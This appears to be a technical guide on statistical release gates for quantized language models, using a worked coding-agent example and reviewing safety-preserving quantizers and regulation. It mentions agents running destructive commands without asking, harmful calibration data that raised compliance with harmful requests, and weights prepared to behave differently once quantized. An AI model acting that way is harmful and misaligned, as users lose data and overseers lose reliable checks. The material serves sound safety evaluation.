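Builds can differ in precision in ways their labels don't show. Ferrara's two "3-bit" builds, which both passed, store 4.01 and 4.31 bits per weight, so they don't fall halfway between "4-bit" and "2-bit". Precision also varies within a single file. Ferrara's "2-bit" Qwen build mixes eight number formats, with about 2.1 bits per weight in the largest layers, 3.6 in the attention layers and 4.5 in the layer that scores the next token.

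Calibration adds differences that file labels don't show, even when the files' makers used the same collection of text. In Singh's comparison of GPTQ and AWQ, changing only the random draw of 128 passages reversed the ranking of the two methods in five of eight combinations of model and benchmark. For Qwen2.5 7B on maths problems, accuracy varied by 4.8 points among the five GPTQ builds and 3.5 among the five AWQ builds, far more than the average difference between the methods.

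Three of the five reversals were on the maths test, where 1,000 problems were too few to reliably measure such small gaps between methods. The two on MMLU are more convincing because the variation between draws there was 1.6 to 5.9 times as large as the uncertainty from the choice of questions.

Singh measured accuracy, and nobody has shown that changing the calibration sample affects confirmations or refusals by similar amounts. Until someone does, a pass should apply only to the file that the team tested. The team can record the file's checksum and rerun the gate if the file changes, as most of Migdał's files did when their maker replaced them. The team would need several builds each of GPTQ and AWQ to choose between the two methods in general.

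### A build that should fail

A gate that passes every build may be testing good builds, or it may be unable to detect a bad one. A team can check this with a positive control, a build it knows is damaged and that the gate should block. Aamir and Bin Adil used the same idea when they looked for a pattern in the activations that marks a model about to abandon its answer. In all eight models, their method found a pattern that had to exist, the difference between conversations with and without an objection, so its failure to find a usable pattern for abandonment in the smaller models was informative.

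The positive control has to be damaged in the behaviour under test. Ferrara's 2.79-bit Qwen build would be a good control for continuing an article but a poor one for refusals, because it had mostly kept them. A model that no longer refuses, like the one Kharinaev and colleagues used, would be better for refusals. SafetyBench would have failed this control, since it did not distinguish that model from the original.

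In Kübler and colleagues' tests, a 4-bit build of Llama 3.3 70B lost 39 points of accuracy in vLLM but much less in transformers, so they suspected a bug in vLLM. Almost any test would catch a loss that large, but the coding company needs to know whether its gate would catch a loss of, say, six points. To check, it could take 60 of the tasks on which the full-precision agent asked, and replace those transcripts with ones from a copy of the agent with a system prompt that forbids asking. This tests the detector and the decision rule on a loss of known size, mixed in with ordinary answers. If the gate doesn't catch the loss, the team should fix the gate before it trusts a pass from the 4-bit build.

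## How many prompts are needed, and how much change should block a release?

The number of prompts and the blocking threshold both depend on whether the gate is meant to catch any loss or only a loss above a set size. In the coding agent example, 52 of the 1,000 tasks lost a confirmation and 24 gained one, for a net loss of 2.8 points. One gate could block the build because the loss is almost certainly real, and another could pass it because the loss is almost certainly under five points.

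### Is the loss real?

McNemar's test, which dates from 1947, uses only the prompts on which the two builds differ. If quantization had no effect on how often the agent asks, each of the 76 changed tasks would be equally likely to be a loss or a gain. Kübler and colleagues recommend an exact one-sided version, which treats each changed task as the toss of a fair coin:

> p = probability of at least 52 heads in 76 tosses ≈ 0.001

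Chance alone would produce this many losses about once in a thousand tests, so the 4-bit build very probably asks less often. The calculation excludes the 924 tasks on which the builds agree.

### Is the loss small enough?

A non-inferiority test starts from the assumption that the build is unacceptable, meaning that its loss is at least as large as the margin. The build passes only if the data rule that out. The calculation needs the standard error, which measures how far the observed change is likely to be from the true one:

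> standard error = √((churn − net change²) ÷ prompts) = √((0.076 − 0.028²) ÷ 1,000) ≈ 0.87 points
>
> upper limit on the loss = 2.8 + 1.645 × 0.87 ≈ 4.2 points

The factor of 1.645 gives a one-sided 95% confidence limit. The build passes with a five-point margin because 4.2 is below 5. It fails with a three-point margin, even though the observed loss is below three points, because the true loss could easily be larger than the observed loss.

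The small standard error comes from comparing the builds prompt by prompt. A team that kept only the totals, 912 and 884, would have to treat them as independent samples. The standard error would then be 1.35 points and the upper limit 5.02, so the same build would fail a five-point margin.

An equivalence test also limits change in the other direction, so it fails a build if the behaviour increases by more than the margin. The usual method is two one-sided tests, equivalent to checking that a 90% confidence interval lies entirely within the margin on both sides. The company already has a separate assertion for needless questions, so a non-inferiority test is enough here.

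The two verdicts on the 4-bit build are compatible because the 90% interval for its loss runs from about 1.4 to 4.2 points, which is above zero and below five. Real builds can also receive both verdicts. Of the 1,707 pairs in Singh's collection, 121 passed an equivalence test with a two-point margin and 390 showed a significant difference. The published counts imply that 11 pairs did both. About 71% did neither, so their evaluations were too small to establish either equivalence or a difference.

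### Why is a significance test a poor gate?

A gate that blocks only statistically significant losses is easier to pass with fewer prompts. If the company had run only 250 tasks and found the same rates, it would have seen 13 losses and 6 gains, a difference that is not significant at the 5% level.

| | 1,000 tasks | 250 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Net loss | 2.8 points | 2.8 points |
| McNemar p-value | 0.001 | 0.08 |
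| Upper limit on the loss | 4.2 points | 5.7 points |
| Gate that blocks a significant loss | Blocks | Passes |
| Gate that requires a loss under 5 points | Passes | Blocks |

Cutting the test to a quarter of its size changes the first gate's verdict from block to pass and the second's from pass to block. A team in a hurry can therefore improve its chances at the first gate by testing less, but doing so hurts its chances at the second, where weak evidence counts against the build.

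Zhuang, Li and Fan (2026), in *Pre-Registering the Detectable Effect*, calculate how large a change must be for a paired test to have an 80% chance of finding it:

> smallest detectable change ≈ (1.96 + 0.842) × √(churn ÷ prompts)

At 10% churn, the smallest accuracy change a test can reliably detect is 8.9 points with 100 prompts and 4.0 with 500. Zhuang and colleagues' pilot compared four models at 16 bits and in a 4-bit format on four benchmarks, with 500 questions each. The largest change in accuracy was 3.2 points, below the 4.0-point threshold. If churn were 5%, the threshold would fall to 2.8 points and the largest change would exceed it. They could not tell which churn rate applied because they had not kept the results for individual questions.

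Very large samples cause the opposite problem. When Kübler and colleagues served a 70-billion-parameter Llama with an FP8 cache and FP8 attention, accuracy on 20,282 questions fell by 0.29 points, with a pooled p-value of 0.025. The upper limit on that loss is about 0.5 points. A team that had agreed to accept a one-point loss should ship this build, but a significance test would block it. The test is meant to detect whether a supposedly lossless change has done any damage, whereas a release gate for quantized models has to allow some damage.

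### A formula for the number of prompts

Singh gives a formula for planning an evaluation, assuming that the true change is zero:

> prompts = ((1.645 + 0.842) × √churn ÷ margin)²

The 1.645 gives a build whose loss equals the margin at most a 5% chance of passing, and the 0.842 gives an unchanged build an 80% chance. In Singh's comparison of GPTQ with AWQ on school-level maths problems, churn was 17.66%. With that churn and a two-point margin, the formula gives a sample size of 2,730 problems, while the experiment used 1,000.

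The next table applies the formula to non-inferiority tests. The 7.6% row is the coding agent, and 12% is the median in Singh's collection.

| Churn | 5-point margin | 3-point margin | 2-point margin | 1-point margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 124 | 344 | 773 | 3,092 |
| 7.6% | 188 | 523 | 1,175 | 4,699 |
| 12% | 297 | 825 | 1,855 | 7,420 |
| 17.66% | 437 | 1,214 | 2,730 | 10,919 |

Halving the margin quadruples the number of prompts needed, and doubling the churn doubles it. The smallest entries are rough because 124 prompts at 5% churn would produce only about six changed answers, too few for the formula's approximation to work well.

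Question difficulty affects the number of prompts needed only through churn. With a two-point margin, GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, needs 749 questions at its typical churn of 4.8%, while the easier MMLU needs 2,164 because its typical churn is 14%. Neither figure applies to confirmations or refusals, so a team has to measure churn for the behaviour it is testing. If a pilot of 200 prompts found 7.6% churn, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 4 to 11%, and planning for the upper end is safer.

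Singh presents the formula as one for equivalence tests with 80% power, but the 0.842 is right only for non-inferiority. At the planned size, an unchanged build has a 20% chance of appearing too much worse by luck. An equivalence test also fails it if it appears too much better, which happens another 20% of the time, so the power is only 60%. To bring the total back to 20%, each side must be limited to 10%, which means replacing 0.842 with 1.282:

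> (1.645 + 1.282)² ÷ (1.645 + 0.842)² ≈ 1.39

An equivalence test therefore needs about 39% more prompts, or 3,781 instead of 2,730 in the maths comparison. Singh explains in the appendix why 1.645 is correct instead of the 1.96 used for two-sided significance tests, but keeps 0.842 for power without making the matching adjustment.

This affects one result in Singh's audit of 16 published claims that a compressed model is equivalent to its original. The claims came from research papers, model cards and vendor documentation. None came with a margin stated in advance or question-by-question results for the tasks behind it. Five had too little information to assess. For the other 11, Singh compared the number of questions used with the number needed for a two-point margin, using churn from similar models because no source reported its own.

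Ten of the 11 had enough questions across the plausible range of churn. The exception was the paper that introduced GPTQ, which used 1,838 questions when the formula gave 2,010, with a range of 1,364 to 4,328. Singh classed that case as unclear. With 1.282 in the formula, the low end of the range is about 1,890, so the evaluation was too small for an equivalence test at any plausible level of churn. The other ten still had enough questions. However, a claim of "no meaningful loss" needs only the one-sided test, and Singh's original figures still apply to that test. Having enough questions shows that a test would have been informative, not that the model would have passed.

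### Smaller test sets

Kübler and colleagues suggest saving time by removing prompts whose result is unlikely to change. They ran the original model ten times on each question of a large knowledge benchmark, with some randomness in how it generated answers, and dropped the questions it always got right or always got wrong. This removed nearly half the set but kept 86% of the flips in a 4-bit build and 89% of those in a build with an FP8 cache.

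Trimming works well for detecting a loss, but it makes the measured loss larger, so the result can't be compared directly with the margin. If a trimmed set has 500 of the original 1,000 tasks and still contains every loss and gain, a 2.8-point loss becomes 5.6 points. The team would have to divide by the original 1,000 before comparing the result with its margin. A trimmed set would also miss any losses on the discarded tasks, which include those where the full-precision agent always asked. A team testing one final build is better off keeping the full set.

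### When the true change is not zero

The planning formula assumes an unchanged build, which is optimistic for a 4-bit one. What matters is the distance between the true loss and the margin:

> prompts ≈ (1.645 + 0.842)² × (churn − loss²) ÷ (margin − loss)²

With 7.6% churn and a three-point margin, the requirement rises steeply as the true loss approaches three.

| True loss (points) | Prompts needed |
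|---|---|
| 0 | 523 |
| 1 | 1,174 |
| 2 | 4,674 |
| 2.8 | About 116,000 |

If the coding agent's true loss is 2.8 points, no test of practical size will show that it is under three. The company would have to improve the build or decide that it can honestly accept a larger loss. With a five-point margin, the test needs only about 960 prompts for the same true loss, so 1,000 is a sensible number.

The company should also decide the number of prompts in advance. If it keeps adding prompts and checking the result until the build passes, it gives a bad build several chances to pass by luck, and the risk of shipping one rises above 5%. Sequential tests allow repeated checks by using a stricter limit at each one.

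### Several answers to the same prompt

Five answers to each of 1,000 prompts are worth less than 5,000 answers to different prompts, because answers to the same prompt tend to be alike. A standard approximation is

> effective answers = total answers ÷ (1 + (answers per prompt − 1) × correlation)

If results for the same prompt have a correlation of 0.6, the 5,000 answers provide about as much information as 1,470 independent ones. Treating all 5,000 as independent would make the interval too narrow by a factor of 1.8.

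Ferrara handled this with a bootstrap over prompts. For the coding agent it would work like this:

1. For each prompt, calculate how often each build asked and subtract one rate from the other. Four out of five against three out of five is a loss of 20 points on that prompt.
2. Draw 1,000 prompts at random from the 1,000, allowing repeats, and average their differences.
3. Repeat this 2,000 times. The loss that only 5% of the averages exceed is the upper limit to compare with the margin.

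The same applies to groups of related prompts. If the 1,000 tasks are 200 situations, each in five wordings, the team should draw situations instead of individual tasks. *Beyond Point Estimates* (2026) derives a non-inferiority test for two models on such grouped data, using a formula instead of repeated draws.

### Rare behaviours

A bootstrap fails completely when nothing happens. If both builds refuse to write malware on all 300 prompts, every redraw also shows no change, and the interval has zero width. An exact limit on the failure rate avoids this:

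> upper limit after no failures = 1 − 0.05^(1 ÷ prompts)

If a build passes all 300 prompts, the one-sided 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate is 0.99%. If users made 5,000 requests a month that the model should refuse, that build could still comply with nearly 50 of them. Lowering the limit to 0.1% would take 2,995 prompts without a failure. When there are no failures, the limit is approximately three divided by the number of prompts.

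Blocking a build after any failure is a simple rule, but its result depends heavily on chance. With 300 prompts, a build with a true failure rate of 0.5% would pass 22% of the time, and one with a rate of 0.1% would be blocked 26% of the time. One failure in 300 puts an upper limit of about 1.6% on the true failure rate, which may or may not be tolerable.

Percentage-point margins can also be far too loose for rare behaviours. A three-point margin would let the rate of writing malware rise from 0.2% to 3.2%, which is sixteen times the original rate. For such behaviours, a limit on the target build's own failure rate is more useful than a limit on the change.

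### How should a team set the margin?

The margin should come from the extra harm that the team will accept in return for a cheaper or faster build:

> margin = acceptable extra harm ÷ (occasions × harm per failure)

The company estimated earlier that users had 1,000 irreversible tasks a month and lost an average of 20 hours to each unconfirmed command. If the company will accept 600 extra lost hours a month, the margin is 600 ÷ (1,000 × 20), or three percentage points, and the 4-bit build fails. To justify a margin of five points, the company would have to accept 1,000 extra hours a month.

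The same 600-hour allowance would give a margin of five points for leaving off-limits files alone and about 13 points for running harmless commands without asking. The 13-point margin is too loose because the estimate leaves out the risk that users who are constantly asked questions will start to approve everything without reading. The allowances also add up, so four behaviours with 600 hours each would permit 2,400 hours in total.

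Some published margins depend at least partly on what the experiment could measure. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026), an audit of decision models, fixes a two-point margin before seeing the data, but that is also the smallest margin its paired comparisons can show. *CoVeR* (2026), a study of when a search agent should call a verifier, uses two points because that is close to the smallest effects its tests could detect. It also reports results for margins of 1 and 1.5 points. A convenient margin can still be acceptable, but someone has to check what it would mean for users.

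Another way to set the margin is to preserve a fixed share of a known benefit. *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators* (2026) sets it at half the benefit of an established method, or at twice the standard error of the original model's score if that is larger. This would be dangerous for the coding agent, because if the company's training had raised confirmations from 10% to 91%, preserving half the benefit would allow a loss of 40 points. The standard-error alternative is worse in one respect, since a noisier test would loosen the margin.

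Margins from medicine do not transfer directly either. *DETECT-3B-Omni is Agnostic of Content and Demographics* (2026) compares its test with CAP-IT, a trial of lower doses and shorter courses of an antibiotic for children with pneumonia. That trial allowed a difference of eight points and found a difference of 0.1, with a 90% interval from −3.8 to 3.9. Its procedure is a good model, but its eight-point margin was based on a judgement about pneumonia treatment and can't be used to decide how many unconfirmed deletions a software company should accept.

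### Absolute floors and caps on churn

If the company also sets a minimum confirmation rate, that test should allow for uncertainty too. The target build's confirmation rate was 88.4%, with a lower 95% limit of 86.7%, so it would pass a minimum of 85% but fail one of 90%. The full-precision build would also narrowly fail the 90% requirement, with a lower limit of 89.7%, so better quantization alone cannot meet it.

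A cap on churn is harder to justify, because it must be set above the noise floor and it counts improvements against the build. Even without a cap, high churn makes a non-inferiority test harder to pass. If the coding agent had the same net loss of 2.8 points but 20% churn, the upper limit on the loss would be 5.1 points instead of 4.2, and the build would fail a test with a five-point margin.

There is still a case for looking at losses separately, because an extra confirmation in one task doesn't help a user whose database was deleted without warning in another. A practical approach is to read the changed transcripts when churn is high, and to block the build if the losses are concentrated in a dangerous type of task. A firm cap on churn makes sense when customers have been promised consistency, such as when they have already approved the original model's decisions one by one.

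### Judging published cut-offs

Whether the coding agent's results block a release depends heavily on the rule. The table applies five rules to the same rates with 1,000 and 250 tasks.

| Rule | 1,000 tasks | 250 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Kübler and colleagues: block if the loss is significant | Block | Pass |
| Kadadekar's cut-off: block if the loss is at least 10 points | Pass | Pass |
| Ferrara's cut-off: block if the loss is at least 3 points and its interval excludes zero | Pass | Pass |
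| Non-inferiority, 5-point margin | Pass | Block |
| Non-inferiority, 3-point margin | Block | Block |

Kadadekar's 10-point cut-off works for its original purpose, which was to find builds whose loss of refusals was too large to dismiss, but it would be very permissive as a release gate. A 10-point loss on the company's irreversible tasks would mean 100 more unconfirmed commands and 2,000 lost hours a month. The rule also has no interval, so losses of 9.9 and 10.1 points get different labels even though no test of this size could tell them apart.

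Kadadekar acknowledges that these cut-offs are practical tolerances not backed by a formal equivalence test, and names one build as close to the line. The results contain three such builds, with losses between 11.4 and 12.3 points. The published percentages are all consistent with 220 refusal prompts, so a 10-point loss is 22 prompts. A rerun could easily move one of those three builds across the line, but the largest losses, of 50 points or more, are not in doubt.

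Ferrara's rule is better because it accounts for uncertainty, but it does so in the build's favour. Among continued articles, the 2.79-bit Qwen build lost 3.0 points of rebuttals, with an interval from a loss of 6.1 to no change. The interval reached zero, so the rule did not fail the build on this measure. A three-point non-inferiority test would have failed it because the loss could have been about twice the margin. Ferrara says that finding no change of three points in the 4-bit builds "does not establish equivalence".

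The three-point rule for the ordinary checks in that study is weaker because it requires no interval. On the 150-question bias test, a three-point drop is a net loss of five questions. If 5% of results changed at random, an unchanged model would lose that many about one time in twenty. Chance could therefore make the ordinary checks look more useful than they are, although the losses of 7.7 and 20 points on that test are too large to be explained by chance.

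### Several assertions at once

Running 20 independent significance tests at the 5% level carries a 64% risk of at least one false alarm. The usual remedy is to make each test stricter, for example by requiring p to be below 0.25%. This lowers the overall risk to about 5% but makes real losses harder to detect. With 1,000 prompts and 7.6% churn, the chance of detecting a true loss of three points falls from about 96% to 74%. Hua and colleagues found that 17.8% of bias changes after quantization were significant before such a correction and 11.4% after it. Some of the changes that lost significance were probably real.

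Combining the behaviours into one test avoids the multiplication but can hide a problem in one of them. Kübler and colleagues saw this with an 8-bit build of Llama 3.1 8B. Its accuracy pooled over six benchmarks fell by 0.11 points, which was not significant (p = 0.21), but a test of the largest drop gave p = 0.014. They recommend flagging a build if the pooled test, the largest-drop test or a third method that combines p-values detects a loss, which allows a false-alarm rate of up to 15%.

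With non-inferiority tests, the gate can require every test to pass, with each kept at the 5% level and no correction for multiple comparisons. If the build's true loss is beyond the margin on any behaviour, it has at most a 5% chance of passing that test, and so at most a 5% chance of passing them all. *CoVeR* corrected its six non-inferiority and equivalence tests for multiple comparisons. That is appropriate when a paper makes a separate claim about each result, but passing the gate supports only one claim, that all the assertions hold.

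Requiring a build to pass every test blocks more good builds. If each test has 80% power, an unchanged build has a 33% chance of passing five independent tests and a 1% chance of passing 20. Keeping the overall chance at 80% requires more prompts for every test. The figures below assume a three-point margin and 7.6% churn.

| Assertions | Power needed in each test | Prompts for each behaviour |
|---|---|---|
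| 1 | 80% | 523 |
| 5 | 95.6% | 951 |
| 20 | 98.9% | 1,306 |

*Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) makes a similar point about leaderboards, where many comparisons call for stricter significance levels and therefore more prompts. The coding company would need nearly 5,000 prompts in total for five assertions and about 26,000 for 20, which is another reason to keep the list short.

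These calculations assume independent tests. Pollanen (2026), in *The Price of Correlated Tests*, examines what happens when tests tend to make the same mistakes. The model in the paper has 1,000 bad candidates for every 10 good ones. Each test wrongly passes a bad candidate 30% of the time and wrongly fails a good one 5% of the time, and the aim is for 99% of the released candidates to be good. If the tests are independent, requiring a pass on eight of them is enough:

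> bad candidates that pass: 0.3⁸ ≈ 0.0066%, or 0.066 of 1,000
>
> good candidates that pass: 0.95⁸ ≈ 66%, or 6.6 of 10

When tests overlap, a flaw that one misses is likely to get past the others too, so each extra test removes fewer bad candidates.

| Correlation between tests | Tests needed | Good candidates kept |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 66% |
| 0.3 | 74 | 30% |
| 0.5 | 5,182 | 10% |

The numbers come from calculations with assumed error rates, not from real release gates, and the 100-to-1 ratio of bad to good candidates makes the target especially demanding. The calculations also treat all the tests as imperfect measures of a single requirement, whereas the company's five assertions cover different requirements. Pollanen notes that allowing a few failures makes sense only for tests of the same thing, and that mandatory requirements belong in separate checks that a model must always pass.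 For example, a build that writes malware should fail even if it asks before deleting files.

The results apply if the company tests confirmations with several similar sets of prompts or similar detectors. Five sets written from the same template may all miss the same failure, so five passes could be little better evidence than one. The ratio of bad to good candidates also matters if the company quantizes a model in many ways and ships whichever build passes. If 20 builds are each worse than the original model by exactly the allowed margin, on average one will pass a non-inferiority test at the 5% level by luck.

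## What should follow a pass or a fail?

The confirmation rate of the coding company's 4-bit agent fell by 2.8 points, with a 90% interval from 1.4 to 4.2. The company's next step should depend on whether its margin is below, within or above that interval.

| Margin | Outcome | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | Pass | The whole interval is below the margin |
| 3 points | Too little data | The margin falls inside the interval |
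| 1 point | Fail | The whole interval is above the margin |

A fail and a result with too little data both stop the release. After a fail, the team has to change something. If there was too little data, it can run a second batch of prompts, but only if it planned for one and set stricter limits for both analyses. A second batch is worth running when the observed loss is well below the margin. If the observed loss is 2.8 points and the margin is three, the team should treat the result as a fail.

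Kadadekar recommends running quality and safety checks in parallel, since a build can start refusing less often while its quality scores hold steady. A team can still use a quick quality test to reject broken files early, as long as every build that passes still goes through the behaviour tests.

One named person, whose targets don't depend on the release date, may grant an exception. Each exception needs a reason, an expiry date and an estimate of the harm. If the loss is at the top of the interval, users would lose 840 hours a month, compared with the 600 the company had agreed to accept. The person granting the exception should sign for the 840 hours.

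The company also keeps a record detailed enough for someone else to repeat the test.

| Item | Entry for the 4-bit agent |
|---|---|
| Files | Checksums of the 4-bit file and the 16-bit original |
| Size | 4.9 measured bits per weight |
| Serving settings | Engine version, hardware, cache precision, chat template, sampling, token limit |
| Test | Checksum of the 1,000 prompts, version of the detector |
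| Counts | 912 and 884 confirmations, with 52 lost and 24 gained |
| Margin | 3 points, with the date on which the company set it |
| Decision | Too little data, who decided, any exception |

### Options after a fail

The simplest remedy for a failed build is to use more bits. For Llama 3.1 8B, moving from Q4_K_M to Q8_0 makes the file about three quarters larger. More bits help only if rounding caused the failure. *Q-resafe* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested AQLM, a quantizer that includes some training, on Llama 2 7B. The full-precision model complied with 0.3% of harmful requests, the 4-bit build with 18.5% and the 8-bit build with 17.1%. Doubling the bits lowered compliance by only 1.4 percentage points, so the training step probably caused most of the increase.

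If the team can find the few sensitive layers, adding bits only there takes less memory than adding them everywhere. Xu and colleagues looked for these layers by rounding one layer's cache at a time to three bits and counting the refusals that disappeared. The most sensitive was the first layer in Qwen but the 32nd of 48 in Yi. In Yi, rounding any one of 33 layers removed more than 10% of refusals, so protecting them all would give up most of the memory saving. Changing the scales isn't reliable either. Using separate scales for groups of 64 channels worked well in Gemma 2 but made the losses in Llama 3.1 about 46% worse.

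Another quantizer or calibration set is easy to try, but the team should read the calibration text first. When Chen and colleagues calibrated AQLM on ten harmful examples instead of ten ordinary conversations, the 4-bit build complied with 77.4% of harmful requests. AQLM trains on its calibration examples, so a method that only uses them to measure activations may be less vulnerable.

A safeguard outside the model can make the loss matter less. The company's software could keep a list of destructive commands and block them until the user approves. If this caught 90% of unconfirmed commands, the full-precision agent's 88 failures would fall to about 9 and the 4-bit agent's 116 to about 12. These estimates are too low if the agent tends not to ask for confirmation when a deletion is hidden inside a script, because the list would probably miss that deletion too. In that case, the company would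 have to test the agent and the safeguard together.

The company can also send risky tasks to the 16-bit agent and the rest to the 4-bit one, or decide not to ship.

### Quantizers that try to preserve alignment

Most quantizers try to reproduce the original model's outputs and give no special weight to refusals. Wee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss*, added a second aim, which is to stay away from the base model, the version that existed before safety training. Their quantizer minimizes

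> distance from the finished model − 0.75 × distance from the base model

Both distances are KL divergences. The first covers the finished model's 500 most likely tokens, and the second covers the 500 tokens on which the two models differ most. The limits matter because rewarding distance from the base model over the whole vocabulary can ruin the build. When the 0.75 was raised to 1, the whole-vocabulary version reached a perplexity of 69,031.

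Chen and colleagues instead repair a build after quantization. They run the original and quantized builds on the same prompts, then train the quantized build to prefer the original's answers. By default, this training changes only the 60% of weights that seem most important for safety.

In *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection*, Al Hakim, Wicaksono and Koto (2026) identify the weights that matter more for safety and fairness than for general ability. They keep those weights at 16 bits and round the others to 4.

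In *Q-realign*, Tan, Song and colleagues (2026) address a different problem, the loss of safety when a company fine-tunes a model. They choose the rounding settings so that the activations for harmless requests barely change, while those for harmful requests become easier to tell apart from them.

| Repair | Measure | Full precision | Quantized, no repair | Quantized, repaired | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
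| Wee and colleagues | Accuracy on SafetyBench | 62.6% | 57.5% | 60.1% | 4 extra minutes on a data-centre card for a 7B model |
| Chen and colleagues | Harmful requests answered | 0.3% | 42.2% | 1.8% | 1.2 GPU-hours |
| Al Hakim and colleagues | Safe answers in Arabic | 31.9% | 24.7% | 89.1% | 60% of weights stay at 16 bits |
| Tan and colleagues | Harmful score after fine-tuning | 40.4 | – | 7.9 | 40 minutes on a consumer card for a 7B model |

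Wee and colleagues recovered about half of the loss that remained with the best rival method. This may overstate the gain, because 60.1% was the best result among the settings they tried, and they reported those settings on the same benchmark. Neighbouring settings scored between 58.1% and 59.7%. SafetyBench is also the multiple-choice test on which a model scored the same with its refusals removed. However, they checked compliance with harmful requests directly on Qwen2 7B, and their build did best there too. The method needs the base model, and they tested it only with both weights and activations at four bits.

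The 42.2% in Chen and colleagues' row almost matches their result for QLoRA, which trains a model after quantizing it. QLoRA did nearly as badly at eight bits, so this repair seems mainly to have undone damage from training. Their test with AWQ involved no training, so it is better evidence about rounding. At one sampling setting, compliance with harmful requests rose from 29.8% to 37.1% after quantization, and fell to 30.6% when they kept the most safety-relevant weights at 16 bits. At two bits, compliance was still 12.4% after the full repair.

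Al Hakim and colleagues' build uses more memory than it appears to. With 60% of the weights at 16 bits and 40% at four, it averages 11.2 bits per weight. Plain FP8 uses about eight, and in the same study it kept the rate of safe answers in Arabic within 1.5 points of the original model's. They also tried keeping only 20% of the weights at 16 bits, which averages about 6.4 bits. That still improved refusals but lowered Llama's SafetyBench score by 2.7 points.

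The jump to 89.1% is suspicious as well. Restoring original weights should bring a build closer to the original, not make it 57 points safer. The software or prompt format may have differed between the runs, or the build may have begun refusing most requests in Arabic. AlpacaEval, the study's test of general helpfulness, is in English, so it cannot rule out the last possibility.

Tan and colleagues' method also changes the model on purpose. They fine-tuned Llama 2 on data that was 5% malicious, and their 8-bit build was much safer than the 16-bit model it came from but 0.7 points less accurate. A company using this method would want the model to refuse far more harmful requests without changing how often it refuses harmless ones, so it would need a minimum standard for the first and a margin for the second.

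### Testing the repaired build

A repaired build needs to go through the whole gate again, because the repair may have changed other behaviour. For example, training the coding agent to refuse more could make it ask needless questions or decline legitimate security work, and rerunning only the failed assertion would miss both.

A repaired build also needs to be tested on fresh prompts. Once the team has read the failures and chosen calibration text to fix them, the old prompts mostly show how well the repair fits those cases. Each additional repair the team tries also gives a bad build another chance to pass by luck. The team could write 2,000 tasks, compare repairs on half of them, and reserve the other half for testing the build it wants to ship. If that build fails, the next candidate needs another unused set.

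Published repairs differ in how well they separate the data used for the repair from the data used to test it. Al Hakim and colleagues chose which weights to protect using AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests, and measured safety on other collections. Chen and colleagues took both their harmful calibration examples and their test requests from AdvBench, so their results are weaker evidence of how a repaired model handles unfamiliar requests.

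### When to run the gate again

| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| Weights, quantizer, calibration data or cache precision | Every check on the target build |
| Engine version, hardware or default settings | Every check, unless the answers match the saved ones exactly |
| System prompt, tools or chat template | Every check on both builds |
| Detector or judge | Scoring of the saved answers from both builds |
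| New language or type of customer | Affected assertions on both builds, with new prompts |
| New full-precision model | Everything, including the choice of margins |

The exact-match shortcut works only when the software always takes the top-scoring token and repeat runs are identical. A serious user complaint should also lead to new prompts, even if nothing in the table has changed.

### What a pass leaves open

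A pass covers only the behaviours the team counted, on prompts like the ones it used. Kadadekar's safety tests, for example, had no prompts about leaking private data, no attacks spread over several turns and no prompts in languages other than English. A build could pass them all even if its behaviour had changed in any of these areas. Reading a sample of real sessions after release is the best way to catch failures on prompts that nobody thought of.

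The comparison also misses faults that both builds share. On 64 of the 1,000 tasks, neither agent asked for confirmation, and the comparison counts those tasks as agreement. Someone can also prepare a model's weights so that the model behaves differently once quantized, and a fixed set of prompts may miss the change.

One response is to drop the comparison with the full-precision agent and evaluate the target build on its own, which catches different problems. Users never interact with the full-precision agent, and a deleted database is just as serious if that agent would have deleted it too.

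| What happens | Comparison, 5-point margin | Minimum standard of 85% |
|---|---|---|
| Both builds ask on 60% of tasks | Passes | Fails |
| Confirmations fall from 98% to 90% | Fails | Passes |
| Answers become twice as long | Fails, if the team counts length | Does not apply |

Harm does depend on how often the shipped agent fails, as the objection says. But a minimum standard requires someone to know what failure rate is acceptable, and for many behaviours nobody does. Comparing the quantized agent with the original lets a team rely on months of experience with the original instead. The comparison also shows which failures a better quantizer could fix. Of the 4-bit agent's 116 failures, 64 also occurred in the original, and those need better training or a safeguard.

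Using both tests adds little work, because the same answers from the target build serve for both. The extra work is running the original, which a team can do once for several target builds. If the team cannot run the original, a minimum standard is the only option.

### What the rules require

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is part of a voluntary code that companies can use to comply with the EU's AI Act. It covers only the most advanced general-purpose models, and its drafters assumed 5 to 15 providers. Signatories carry out a full risk assessment before a model goes on the market, and lighter evaluations at "trigger points" they define themselves. The chapter's examples include time, training compute, user access and the computing power available when the model runs. Numerical precision isn't among the examples, but a provider could add it.

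Signatories to the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice don't have to repeat parts of an earlier assessment that are "still appropriate". If a four-bit model passed a gate, that would be evidence that the assessment of the 16-bit version still applies, for the behaviours the gate counts. Close benchmark scores would be weaker evidence, but the code considers them when deciding whether a model needs external evaluation. According to *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* on Kris Yotam's wiki, a provider can skip that evaluation if its model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies, which depends partly on comparable benchmark performance. Signatories must also keep detailed safety records for at least ten years, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

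The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, requires developers of frontier models to publish a transparency report when they deploy a new model or "a substantially modified version" of an existing one, as quoted in Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). That phrase alone doesn't settle whether rounding a model to four bits is a substantial modification. Developers must also publish a safety framework that covers, among other things, how they assess catastrophic risks when deciding to deploy, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025). Such risks involve harm to more than 50 people or over $1 billion in damage from one incident, so the law doesn't normally cover unconfirmed deletions or stereotypes.

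Ferrara argues that rules of this kind should require evaluators to state the precision and configuration they tested, and that developers should retest quantized builds with open-ended questions in several languages. Ferrara opposes requiring any particular remedy. Asking a model to reason before it answers roughly halved the stereotyping effect in some model families but did not reduce it in others.

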